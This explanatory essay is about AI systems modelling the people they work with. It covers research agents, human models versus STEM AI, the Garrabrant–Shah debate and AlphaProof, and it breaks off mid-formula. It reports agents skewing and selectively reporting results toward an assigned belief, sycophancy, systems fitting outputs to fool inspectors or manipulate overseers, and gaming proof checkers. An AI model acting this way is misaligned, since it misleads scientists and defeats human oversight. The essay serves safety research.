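# Why AI research assistants come to model the people they work with

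## What it means for an AI system to model a person

An AI system's human model is the information that lets it predict what people believe, want, approve of or do. AI systems that help with research may need a lot of this information, because they take requests from scientists, report back to them and increasingly draft the papers that other scientists judge. Some people who work on AI safety think these tasks force a system to learn about people. Others would rather build systems that know about science but know as little as possible about people.

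Most AI research assistants run on a language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to answer users and act for them. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, such as a search engine or a programming environment, so it can act as well as answer.

Suppose a political scientist gives an agent survey data on immigration and support for the welfare state, and types, "see whether this effect is real and write it up". The agent has to work out what she means, explain to her what it found, write a paper for readers it knows nothing about, and get that paper past reviewers. All four tasks involve people, but in different ways.

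### Where people enter a research request

A specification states a task exactly enough that success can be checked without guessing what someone meant. The political scientist's request falls well short of that, because it doesn't say which countries she has in mind, which measure of support to use, or which other influences to hold constant. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) examined her question, starting from 42 human research teams who had analysed the same survey data. Teams with pro-immigration views tended to find that immigration raises support for welfare, and teams with anti-immigration views tended to find the reverse. Miao and colleagues then gave AI agents the data, the question and one short paragraph stating a belief about immigration. Without being told what to find, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between the two groups of human teams.

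A single word, such as "volume", can make a request ambiguous. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents independently analysed the same trading data from the New York Stock Exchange. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found it rising by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found it falling by 4.6%. Both are valid meanings of "volume", and the data cannot show which one the person asking had in mind. When the request did not specify a measure, the choice depended on the underlying model. On a question about market efficiency, 87% of the agents running on one Anthropic model chose one family of measures, while every agent running on a second Anthropic model chose a different family.

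AI agents can disagree even when the question is precisely specified. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and ran about 5,000 analyses on three datasets. The agents still disagreed, even after an AI auditor had removed the invalid runs. The share of "supported" verdicts was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, when the prompt openly encouraged fishing for support than when it called the hypothesis implausible. Only calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a much smaller effect, which is in some tension with Miao and colleagues' finding that a stated belief is enough to change results. The long search in Miao and colleagues' study may explain the difference. Their agents worked through 100 models each with every earlier result in view, and the gap between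 the two groups was near zero in the first round and grew from there.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and identified 203 cases in which a researcher rewrote a question after seeing the answer. In 176 of them, the rewrite added information. The original question had lacked scope (a period, place or population) in 45% of those cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. They then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions and ran three agents on them. The answers served the original questions less well, though their citations stayed about as accurate. The agents mostly showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing, and when they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued.

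Losing scope or terminology caused most of the harm in that experiment, while losing preferences often made no significant difference. Three junior researchers are a thin basis for generalising, but the result suggests that an agent mainly needs to know what a scientist is studying, and that her preferences matter less.

An agent could ask the person it works with, but deciding when and how to ask already requires some view of what that person knows. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a review of 198 interactive systems, contrasts two ways of responding to a vague request. A system can propose one interpretation for the user to revise, or it can offer several alternatives to choose from. The two designs rest on different assumptions about what the user can recognise or correct.

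An assistant also needs to model the person when it explains a result, because the right explanation depends on what they already know. In the logs of Miao and colleagues, two agents with opposite beliefs got almost the same negative estimate from a simple regression. The agent with the anti-immigration belief recorded it as evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare. The other attributed it to differences between countries and went on to compare each country only with itself over time. To follow the second agent's reasoning, a statistician needs one sentence, while a policy adviser needs a paragraph and probably an example.

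The paper then shows readers only one of the 100 analyses that each agent tried, and someone or something has to choose which one. This was one of the points where an agent's assigned belief influenced the result. The analysis it finally reported leaned further towards that belief than the average analysis in its last round.

Reviewers caught little of this. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 reports, and a majority of human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field passed 78% of a sample of 40. The human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly, and they saw a summary of each analysis rather than the search behind it. Reports with opposite conclusions passed at similar rates, so passing review did not show that a report's conclusion was right. If a developer rewarded a system for getting reports accepted, knowing what reviewers overlook would help the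 system as much as knowing about immigration.

### Human models, user models and self-models

The term "human model" comes from *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay by Kumar and Garrabrant, who were then affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group. They use it for models that a system learns from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, observed behaviour and approval, and for models that imitate other parts of human thinking. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from how people judge things with limited time and information, and a human model in their sense captures how people judge. Their example is a highly accurate predictor of whether people will say yes or no to a described outcome. Such a predictor could be perfect even when the people it predicts are mistaken.

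A user model is a human model of the particular person the system is working for. For example, if an agent's human model covers how economists generally use the word "volume", its user model would add that the economist it is working for always means shares.

Theory of mind is the ability to infer another's beliefs, aims and knowledge and to use them to predict behaviour. Someone opens a drawer, and an observer concludes that he wants a cup and thinks it is in there. One long-standing account in cognitive science, which *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) builds on, treats this as probabilistic inference. The observer asks which goals would make the person's words and actions sensible:

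$$p(g \mid u, a) \propto p(u, a \mid g)\, p(g)$$

Here $g$ is a possible goal, $u$ is what the person said and $a$ is what the person did. If an economist asks about volume after deleting the price column from her file, the deletion is hard to explain under the goal "dollar volume", so that goal becomes less probable. The human model supplies the quantities on the right-hand side. Theory of mind is the ability to use them, and a system can have much of this information but use it badly.

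A self-model, unlike a model of a person, is the information an AI system has about what it is, what it can do and what its own outputs cause. In a 2019 proposal called *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Steven Byrnes imagined a system that learns from the whole internet, including about people, but has no concept of "me". It might learn from news stories that an AI project is running on a certain supercomputer in Mexico without concluding that it is that project. A commenter objected that a system predicts the world better if it knows its outputs affect the world, so a strong predictor may well acquire a self-model anyway, and that nobody knows how to prevent this. Byrnes conceded that one of his three examples was less clear than he had thought. Whether or not such a system can be built, the proposal shows that the two kinds of model are separable in principle. Persuasion uses both, because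 to choose the wording that will win over a reviewer, a system has to predict how the reviewer will react and treat its own text as something that affects that reaction.

### From statistical traces to written profiles

An AI system can model a person to a greater or lesser degree, and the simplest forms can arise without anyone intending them. Formally, a language model is a probability distribution over the next piece of text given the text before it, $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$. The formula has no term for people, but people wrote the text, and what an author believes is a good guide to what the author will write next.

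In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) used an invented encyclopedia to show that a network trained to predict text can learn to represent what an author believes. A third of the encyclopedia's authors believe one set of statements, A, a third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article contains ten statements by a single unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles, and found that a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state early in an article with 98% accuracy. When he started the network in the average state for A-type articles, 89% of the text it generated was A-type.

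Three kinds of author with sharply different beliefs make for a very easy test, and Andreas claims only that real language models sometimes form approximate and partial representations of an author. He also gives a less artificial example. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings, and found a single unit inside it that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. Setting that unit to a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote.

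From what a user writes in a conversation, an AI system can form a representation of her, including how expert she is or what answer she hopes for. This representation is in the network's internal activity, which she cannot see. Researchers look for it with probes, which are simple classifiers they train on that activity.

The most explicit kind of user model is a written document. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant with a second agent dedicated to keeping notes on the user. It stores past sessions, an analysis of each session, and an overall profile of the person's coding preferences and interaction style. Such a profile may contain no more information than the hidden representation, but someone can open, correct or delete it.

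### How a system comes by a human model

The encyclopedia illustrates the most familiar route, training on human writing. Developers first train a general-purpose model on an immense number of examples from across the internet, a stage the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls pre-training. People wrote most of that text, and a lot of it is about people.

A system can also learn to model people through training based on their approval. Reinforcement learning trains a system by making outputs more likely when they earn a higher score. If human raters supply the score, the system benefits from learning anything that predicts their approval, including things that have nothing to do with quality. One possible result is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true. If the score comes from a check on correctness, as when a program verifies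 a mathematical proof, the system has much less to learn about people.

Or designers can put the model there on purpose, as Zhou and colleagues did. Training can serve the same purpose. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes an assistant for generating images that practises on a user simulator, a language model that plays the part of a user. The experimenters take a detailed image description, hide some of the details, and reward the assistant for recovering them through conversation before the simulated user runs out of patience. The reward goes directly to working out what someone wants. (During training, "someone" is another language model, so the assistant may partly be learning how language models imitate people, which is presumably why the experimenters went on to test it with real users.)

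These routes matter for anyone who wants a science-only AI, meaning a system trained on science, engineering or mathematics and kept, as far as possible, from learning about people or itself. Removing text about people from the training data closes only the first route. If human raters then score the system's explanations, it can start learning what raters like, and a designer can add a user profile at any time. A system that began with no knowledge of people and received only scores would probably learn the raters' tastes in explanations long before it learned any general psychology, but those tastes are what it would need to know to get a bad explanation past them.

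It is hard to keep all information about people out of the data an AI system learns from. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that a task contains information about whoever set it. A transit system is for human passengers, and even an abstract puzzle reflects the people who designed it.

### Must, do, and need to

Arguments about research assistants often run together three claims that call for different evidence.

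One claim is that a useful assistant must model people. *Thoughts on Human Models* gives the basic reason, although it argues for caution about human models. People leave out things they care about when they write explicit objectives, and it is hard to see how a machine could turn a vague request into a correct specification without modelling whoever made it. The paper acknowledges that people could write the specifications themselves, which leaves a gap in the argument. The claim is therefore strongest for the political scientist's one-line request and much weaker for a scientist who arrives with a fully defined problem.

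Another claim is that today's assistants do model people, and whether it is true depends on how much modelling is meant. The evidence Andreas collects supports a limited form, in which systems hold traces of authors. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, research agents filled gaps from their training more than from anything they had worked out about the person asking, which counts against assuming that such agents keep a good model of the user. Even if assistants do turn out to represent their users in detail, that would not show that they have to, since they may do it only because their developers trained them on the internet.

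The last claim is that scientific discovery itself requires a human model. But whether a proof is valid or a molecule binds to a protein doesn't depend on who is asking. The social sciences do require modelling people, though a study of attitudes to immigration needs a model of the survey population, not of the scientist using the system. Kumar and Garrabrant raise the possibility that the best way to match human performance at some kinds of thinking is to copy parts of human cognition, which may also copy information about human preferences. A system that makes discoveries with no human model would refute the claim about discovery for its own field, but not the claim about useful assistants, because somebody still has to choose the problem and explain the answer.

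Kumar and Garrabrant's main reason for wanting AI systems without human models is that people can check such systems' work more reliably. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network and people inspect the plan before it is built. If the system knows a lot about transit and little about people, the inspectors' approval is decent evidence that the plan is good. If it also knows what inspectors approve of, it may have fitted the plan to them, so their approval is weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a system with an accurate model of people is not far from one that uses the model to manipulate them.

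## STEM AI: a proposal for a science system without models of people

Kumar and Garrabrant don't estimate how much less the inspectors' approval of a transit plan is worth when the system that drew it up models people. Invented numbers show how large the loss could be.

Suppose 20% of the plans a system might produce are good, and inspectors like 90% of the good ones. If the system knows nothing about people, its bad plans are bad in ways that have nothing to do with inspectors, who wrongly like only 5% of them. If the system knows what inspectors look for, they wrongly like 30%. With $G$ for a plan that is good and $L$ for a plan that looks good, Bayes' rule gives

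$$P(G \mid L) = \frac{P(L \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(L \mid G)\,P(G) + P(L \mid \text{not } G)\,P(\text{not } G)}$$

The chance that a plan inspectors like is good is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or 82%, without a human model and 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or 43%, with one. The share of good plans is the same in both cases, but with a human model, a plan that inspectors like is more likely to be bad than good.

A system that understands passengers would presumably also draw better plans, which these numbers don't account for. If inspectors still liked 30% of the bad plans, good plans would have to rise from 20% to 60% of the output to bring the figure back to 82%. That might happen with a transit network, which is hard to plan without any idea of how passengers behave, but it seems much less likely with a transistor.

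The argument also depends on human judgement being the only check. An engineer who can test a transistor doesn't have to judge the design by how it looks. In theorem proving, a working example of this kind of science, a program can check every step.

Leaving out the human model doesn't remove the problem entirely, because engineers will rework a system whose plans fail inspection and stop when a plan passes. Suppose half of the reworked versions have the 5% rate and half have the 30% rate. Inspectors pass 22% of the plans from the first half and 42% from the second, so about two thirds of the plans they pass come from the versions that fool them more often. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this effect but consider it weaker, because it acts only when people rework the system, while a system with a human model can fit every output to its inspectors.

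One commenter on the essay objected that a system whose plans satisfy people must already have some information about what people want, so no audit is fully independent. That is true, but the calculation only requires that the system has less information about what inspectors overlook. The commenter also thought that building the system correctly matters far more than keeping an independent audit. Someone confident of doing that will care less about audits, but the essay is addressed to people who aren't sure they have built the system correctly.

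### Manipulation, bugs and unwanted minds

Inspectors also have to worry about behaviour nobody asked for. *Thoughts on Human Models* lists breaking into secure systems, manipulating the operators and hiding activity from them. A system can do all of these more easily if it can predict what mistakes people make and which loopholes they overlook, which is why the essay claims that modelling people is close to manipulating them.

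A commenter called this magical thinking and gave the example of a police data scientist who fits a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve. Nobody would worry that the model is close to a system that commits the perfect crime. The example does show that a prediction about people isn't dangerous by itself, since the police model can't plan or act, but it is less reassuring about an agent that has learned the same facts and can do both.

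Human models could also make ordinary programming errors worse. Suppose a team intends to build a system for a limited task but mistakenly builds one that pursues an objective without limit, and someone has also put a minus sign in front of the objective. If the objective was to give people what they want, the system now works towards what they least want, whereas a reversed puzzle-solving objective could still cause a disaster, but not one aimed at anybody. Kumar and Garrabrant offer this as a toy example, and at least two commenters found it implausible that anyone would build a powerful system that way. Even without a sign error, a misbehaving system is more likely to produce the very worst outcomes if its behaviour depends on what people value. A related risk is that if a system has people's values in its objective, outsiders have a reason to threaten those values to extort it.

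The essay's two remaining concerns are more speculative. The first is "mind crime", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating a computation that matters morally, for example because it can suffer. A detailed enough model of a person might be such a computation. The second is that predicting people who pursue goals might produce a component that pursues its own goals, although Kumar and Garrabrant think human models make this only slightly more likely. Both concerns depend on a system modeling people by simulating something like them, which goes far beyond storing a list of someone's coding preferences.

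### Training on science alone

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) turned the essay's advice into a design called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which work out what a network is computing from its internal activity, to make sure the model's computation concerns only those problems.

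The probes described earlier can show that a network holds some piece of information, but a probe that finds nothing doesn't prove that the information is absent. This makes it hard to show that a STEM AI system has no information about people, especially because the subject is so broad.

Hubinger judges each proposal by four criteria. One is outer alignment, which is whether people would like a model that actually pursued the objective its developers trained it on. He thinks STEM AI probably fails this test, because the best possible solver of science problems would have what he calls convergent instrumental goals. These are goals that help with almost any other goal, such as acquiring resources. They would put the system in conflict with people, over electricity for example, even if it knew nothing about them.

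Inner alignment is the question of whether training produces a model that pursues the intended objective. The hope is that a model that never considers anything outside its science problems would never behave harmfully. Hubinger points out that this restriction isn't quite enough, because a model that reasons only about science could still create other models that reason about other things. For example, it might design a general learning algorithm that could learn about people from whatever data it was given.

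He sees two ways to close the gap. Developers could try to prevent the model from optimising internally, meaning searching for the option that best meets some goal. Or they could allow only "myopic" search, in which the model judges an output by a fixed standard and not by what the output will cause. He expects either condition to be easier to enforce in a system without human models, because modelling an agent tends to make a model more like an agent itself. So he thinks STEM AI might be safe overall, even though its objective isn't, if the methods for controlling its internal workings succeed.

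The other two criteria concern competitiveness. One is whether a leading team could train the system without losing its lead. Hubinger left this open in May 2020 because it depended on how well machine learning would do on hard science problems compared with language. The other is whether the finished system would do what people want advanced AI for. He calls this one of the proposal's biggest sticking points, since a system confined to science can't do most jobs. But protein folding or nanotechnology might be worth more than everything else advanced AI could offer, and STEM AI might be a good substitute for someone who mainly wants cures for major diseases.

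STEM AI would be useless for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, because its safety depends on not modeling people and alignment requires modeling them. Hubinger says no other proposal on his list has this limitation. He worries that STEM AI would produce technology that makes powerful AI easier to build without making it safer.

One possible remedy is to use the system for science that could help with alignment indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). Hubinger is unsure whether this is possible or would help. It would also be an odd goal for a system meant to avoid modeling people, since an emulated brain is about as complete a model of a person as anyone could have.

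### Who supplies the missing information

STEM AI faces all four difficulties that Kumar and Garrabrant concede come with avoiding human models: putting the system to good use, turning vague tasks into specifications, keeping out implicit information about people, and matching the performance of systems that do model people.

Suppose a system has mastered theorem proving or atom-by-atom manufacturing, but does not evaluate which theorems are worth proving or which objects are worth making. Giving everybody, or only a few people, access to it would not obviously lead to a future they would want. Under this proposal, either a person or another system without human models has to turn what they want into problems the system can work on.

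A commenter argued that keeping information about what people want out of a system limits how useful it can be. Each bit of that information halves the number of behaviours the system still has to choose between, so twenty bits are enough to pick one behaviour out of about a million. On this view, the most useful system has the most bits and interprets them correctly, which means it understands people very well.

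Some of the bits can come from the user instead. A chemist supplies many of them when she asks for a molecule that binds to a given protein, stays stable at room temperature and is harmless below a stated dose. The system needs to understand binding, stability and toxicity, but not the chemist. This works as long as she can think of everything that matters and write it down, which the political scientist did not do in her one-line request.

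### Could scientific papers be free of human models?

Training a system "on science" would most naturally mean training it on scientific papers, which people write to convince other people. Authors decide with readers in mind which result to lead with, which objections to answer in advance and how strongly to word a claim. A network will predict the text of papers better if it learns what authors believe, as Andreas's small network did with its invented encyclopedia, and what they think their readers will accept.

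Journals make this worse because they only publish papers that editors and reviewers have accepted, so a collection of peer-reviewed papers is a collection of successful attempts to pass a human audit. *Thoughts on Human Models* compares a system with a human model to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject. A system trained only on published papers does both to some extent, because it can learn what reviewers accept as well as the science.

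How much a system could learn from this depends on what else is in the collection. Accepted papers alone provide examples of success but little contrast with failure. Rejected manuscripts, or the reviews sent to editors, would show which changes persuaded reviewers. Someone who wanted a science-only AI would have good reason to leave out those manuscripts and reviews first.

Hubinger's proposal avoids some of this because he specifies abstract problems rather than the scientific literature. A file of measured protein structures or a set of equations to solve contains no attempt to persuade. It still reflects human choices, such as which proteins to measure. One commenter on the 2019 essay went further, arguing that nearly all practical concepts are implicitly human, with quantum field theory as a possible exception.

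Another commenter replied that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, and that nobody needs knowledge untouched by people. It seems right, then, to judge material by whether it creates those hazards. Knowing how authors talk reviewers out of an objection helps a system get a flawed design past an inspector, while knowing that biochemists like to study human proteins doesn't. By this test, raw measurements and formal proofs are reasonable material for STEM AI, and the discussion sections of papers are poor. A corpus of whole papers would inevitably contain models of people, including the kind that damages audits. But without the papers, the system would lose most of what scientists have explained to one another in prose.

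### A model of scientists that predicts discoveries

*Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023) offers some evidence on the last of the four difficulties, performance. Sourati and Evans asked whether a system predicts discoveries better if it is given information about where scientists are working as well as what they have found.

They define a discovery as the first published report that a known material has a certain property, such as that a compound turns heat into electricity or an existing drug treats a disease. They start from a network in which each paper links all the materials, properties and authors that appear in it. A program then takes random walks through the network. It starts at a property, picks a paper that mentions it, picks a material or an author from that paper, moves to another paper with the same material or author, and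 carries on.

Sourati and Evans treat each walk as a sentence, delete the authors' names from it, and train a network that places items close together if they appear in similar walks. Their predictions are the 50 materials closest to the property. The authors still shape the final map, even though it doesn't include them. If someone who studies ferroelectricity (electric polarisation that can be reversed) has also worked with lead titanate, many walks will go from the property through that person to the material. That person is also more likely than most to test whether lead titanate is ferroelectric.

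Sourati and Evans compared their method with an earlier one that learned from the words of abstracts but not from who wrote them. For three energy-related properties, they made predictions from papers published before 2001 and checked them against discoveries up to the end of 2018. The share of correct predictions was, on average, about double that of the text method. For about 4,000 approved drugs and 100 diseases, the share was 43% higher than with research content alone.

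They then used papers published before 2020 to predict which drugs and vaccines researchers would try against COVID-19. Two versions of the method got 36% and 38% of their predictions right within a year, compared with 10% for the text method. The version in Nature Human Behaviour, also titled *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, gives the improvement as "up to 400%". But going from 10% to 38% is an increase of 280%, so the 400% appears to be the ratio of the two rates, 3.8, rounded up.

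Some of the gain did not depend on information about people. When Sourati and Evans limited the walks to materials and left out authors, the method still did much better than the text method on the energy-related properties. They suspect that vague words in titles and abstracts had made the text method less accurate. Information about authors helped most for properties with little literature. Where there was plenty, the walks without authors sometimes did about as well.

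In the COVID-19 test, a prediction counted as correct if the drug entered a clinical trial, whether or not the drug worked. One successful prediction was the hormone progesterone, which the walks reached through papers on virology, immunology and sex differences in disease, much as the researchers who proposed the trials did. So the method was good at predicting what scientists would decide to test, and a model of people would be expected to help with that. The result would be stronger evidence against STEM AI if the human model had made the system better at finding drugs that work.

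The second half of the study comes closer to showing that. Sourati and Evans instead used the model to look for ideas that scientists were unlikely to have. They scored each candidate material on its scientific plausibility, based on the text of the literature, and on its distance from the property, measured by travelling from author to author. A setting called $\beta$, from −1 to 1, controlled how the two scores were mixed. Negative values favour ideas within easy reach of the scientists in a field, positive values favour ideas out of their reach, and zero ignores where the scientists are. At −1 and 1, plausibility no longer counts.

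Most of the ideas at high values of $\beta$ had never been tested, so the researchers could not check them against later papers. For about 45% of the properties, they could instead calculate a score from theory or from databases of protein interactions. As $\beta$ rose above zero, the chance that scientists would publish the idea fell quickly, but the average theoretical score did not drop until $\beta$ was nearly 0.4. Until then, the average was higher than that of published discoveries. The most consistently promising values of $\beta$ were between 0.2 and 0.3.

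Evans told UChicago News that scientists neglect some good ideas because they do well when others use their work, so they stay close to what others are studying. A system with no information about scientists has to work at $\beta = 0$. It may find a good idea, but it can't tell whether other laboratories are about to find it too. The study scored the neglected ideas theoretically, not by experiment, so it doesn't prove that they are better. It does suggest that a model of people can be useful in science even when nobody needs to be understood, persuaded or pleased.

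This human model is very thin, however. It records who has worked on what and with whom, but not what a reviewer believes or which arguments would persuade her, so it would be little help in getting a bad design past inspectors. Sourati and Evans themselves warn of a different use that scientists may dislike, in which somebody uses such a system as a "scoop-machine" to get to other people's results before they do. For two of the three energy-related properties, 40% of the 50 authors whom the method ranked highest published a discovery within a year.

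### Garrabrant and Shah on where to draw the line

In February 2021 Garrabrant discussed the proposal with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind who had doubts about it. They spent much of the time on iterated amplification, a scheme in which people train stronger AI systems by breaking hard questions into easier ones with the help of AI systems. Garrabrant worried that any scheme built around human overseers would give a system a lot of information about humans.

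Shah preferred to talk about how much a system models people, on a scale from 0 to 10. He thought this depends mainly on what people want the system to do, and less on where its training feedback comes from. A system that designs transistors will mostly learn about transistors even if humans score its work, while a system that sells things will learn about customers however its developers train it. He favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

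Shah conceded during the conversation that a system receives much more information about people if overseers judge its reasoning as well as its results. For a physics system he guessed ten times as much, a number he said he had made up. For marketing he thought it would add perhaps 1%, because the task already requires so much information about people. If Shah is right about tasks, a research assistant will learn a lot about people however it is trained, since explaining results and writing for reviewers are tasks about people, while a system that only solves the equations can learn very little about them.

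Garrabrant's reasons had changed since 2019, when he mainly worried that a system which models people might turn into one that manipulates them. His main worry now was that an overseer could not tell the two apart. He thought that with twenty years of serious work, people might learn to distinguish a model that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about humans. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a model that is trying to manipulate its overseer from one that models the overseer for legitimate reasons. A ban on models thinking about people at all would be crude, but it might be enforceable.

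This seems to be their real disagreement. Shah was more optimistic about oversight, including tools that look for deception inside a network and tests of what a system would have done in other circumstances. If such methods work, banning human models gives up a lot of usefulness for little extra safety. If they don't, an overseer who reads a clear and friendly explanation from a research assistant can't know whether the explanation is meant to inform or to win approval.

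Shah thought AI could almost certainly do superhuman science on particular problems without modelling people, and gave DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold as an example. He would have bet against a system that reasons well about science in general without modelling people, because it would have to discover how to reason by something like evolution, and learning from humans is much easier. Garrabrant was less sure that humans have that much to teach. Programs had already learned to play Go without modelling people, and he thought something similar might work for mathematics and perhaps for parts of physics. He conceded that this kind of search has its own danger, because it may produce reasoning that people find alien and hard to follow.

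Garrabrant thought there was a small but not negligible chance that such a system would be enough to get the world safely through the arrival of powerful AI. Steven Byrnes, who had proposed the self-unaware oracle, asked from the audience how that could plausibly happen. Garrabrant said he had no good answer in terms of physics as we know it. He had earlier mentioned a plan he called silly, in which the system would turn Jupiter into a supercomputer and invent brain scanning, and a vast number of simulated people would then be run to work out what to do next. He has also said that the 2019 essay had so little influence probably mainly because there was no workable alternative to human models.

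Shah thought the approach based on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. He accepted that a science-only system might be less risky while AI was only somewhat more capable than people, but a science-only system far beyond that level frightened him more. A system with goals might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world. It could then learn about people very quickly, without anyone having taught it to care what they want. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such a system forever.

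More recent work has mostly taken other approaches to safety. In *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe building less general systems and using them only in narrow domains as an "obvious approach", but they prefer a general system that predicts without acting. LawZero, the organisation developing this system, wants to train it to explain what people write instead of imitating it.

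Shah wants AI to help with alignment research, the one job that STEM AI can't do. In a later comment in *rohinmshah's shortform*, he compares using AI for this work to hiring people, ideally people more competent than he is. One risk he mentions is hiring someone whose work looks good only because he is bad at evaluating it. He thinks this risk is more severe with AI and needs mitigating, but that it isn't a reason to stop hiring.

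## AlphaProof: mathematical proofs without a model of the user

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, was a good test of Garrabrant's guess that the methods behind Go programs might also work for mathematics. It finds proofs by trial and error and builds on AlphaZero, the company's program for Go, chess and shogi. Together with a second system for geometry, it achieved a silver-medal score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system in enough detail to show where people are involved.

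AlphaProof takes a mathematical statement and returns a proof. It receives no information about who wants the proof or why, so it has no basis for modeling the user. That makes it a strong counterexample to the claim that a system has to model people to produce useful research.

### Proofs that a program can check

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which mathematicians state theorems precisely enough for a computer to check the proofs. A small program called the kernel does the checking. One very simple theorem in Lean is

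$$\forall P\, Q,\; P \wedge Q \rightarrow Q \wedge P$$

which means that if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold. To prove it, a user types commands called tactics. The tactic `intro P Q h` gives the assumption the name h and leaves "Q and P" as the goal, and `simp [h]` finishes the proof by simplifying the goal with that assumption. Lean turns the tactics into a complete logical argument, which the kernel accepts or rejects.

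The kernel rejects a proof with a gap in it, even if the proof is worded confidently or includes an answer to a likely objection. Unlike the system that designs transit networks, a system that learns only from the kernel gains nothing by learning what persuades people.

AlphaProof could still gain by exploiting the proof-checking software. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents an open collection of 7,559 Lean statements led by Google DeepMind, warns that a model can change the definitions around a theorem so that Lean's kernel accepts something other than the intended statement. Hubert and colleagues recheck every finished proof with the standard Lean program and allow only Lean's three usual axioms.

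### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

At the centre of AlphaProof is a neural network with 3 billion parameters. It reads Lean's display of what remains to be proved, suggests tactics to try next, and estimates how many steps the proof still needs. A search program runs the suggested tactics in Lean and continues from the most promising results. At each state $s$ it picks the tactic $a$ with the highest value of

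$$Q(s,a)+c(s)\,\pi^{1/\tau}(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

Here $Q$ is higher when fewer steps are estimated to remain after $a$, $\pi$ is the probability the network assigns to $a$, and $N$ counts how often the search has tried a tactic. $c$ and $\tau$ control how widely the search explores. The search therefore favours tactics that seem to lead to short proofs, but it also explores likely ones that it has seldom tried.

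AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for every tactic it uses, so shorter proofs score better. If a tactic splits the goal into independent parts, only the part with the longest proof counts. Two parts that take three and ten tactics score −10 rather than −13, which encourages AlphaProof to split problems into parts of similar difficulty. The reward doesn't measure whether a mathematician could follow the proof.

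The network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of publicly available code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate human tactics from about 300,000 examples in Mathlib, a library of Lean proofs that its users write and maintain.

Reinforcement learning came next, and it needed a great many problems. Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but a prover needs a new statement each time, and people had written far too few in Lean. DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model, to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, starting from about 2,500 translations experts had made by hand. Gemini turned roughly a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, many of them different translations of the same problem.

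Many of these translations were probably wrong. In a test before the Olympiad, the translator got 60% of 50 Olympiad problems right on a single attempt, according to a panel of about three Lean experts. This hardly matters for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement, and AlphaProof can learn from proving or disproving it.

A program called the matchmaker assigns the statements and randomly selects whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove each one. It prioritizes "interesting" problems, meaning those AlphaProof has rarely tried or solves only some of the time. This has little to do with what mathematicians find interesting. Hubert and colleagues describe giving AI a sense of mathematical taste as an open research question. The network learns from the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepts, though a tenth of each training batch comes from Mathlib's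 human proofs.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also does extra training specific to each problem. Gemini, with some help from simpler programs, writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases or generalisations, and AlphaProof trains on them until it can prove the original or runs out of time. On past Olympiad problems outside geometry, this raised the share solved from 43.7% to 58.3%, but took an average of 500 days of computing on one of Google's AI chips per problem.

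### Who did what at the 2024 Olympiad

The Olympiad's organisers supplied the problems, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The two judges were the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the problems.

Lean experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand. The judges had said they cared mainly about whether the system could solve a formally stated problem. In a side experiment, the automatic translator also successfully translated three of the five, the same three AlphaProof went on to solve.

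The experts failed to translate Problem 5 within the first day. In this problem, a snail has to cross a board with hidden monsters, and the solver has to find how many attempts guarantee success. It was presumably hard to translate because the snail can change its route based on what it has learned, and a formal statement has to cover every such strategy.

Most of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For example, Problem 1 asked for every real number $\alpha$ such that

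$$\lfloor \alpha \rfloor + \lfloor 2\alpha \rfloor + \cdots + \lfloor n\alpha \rfloor$$

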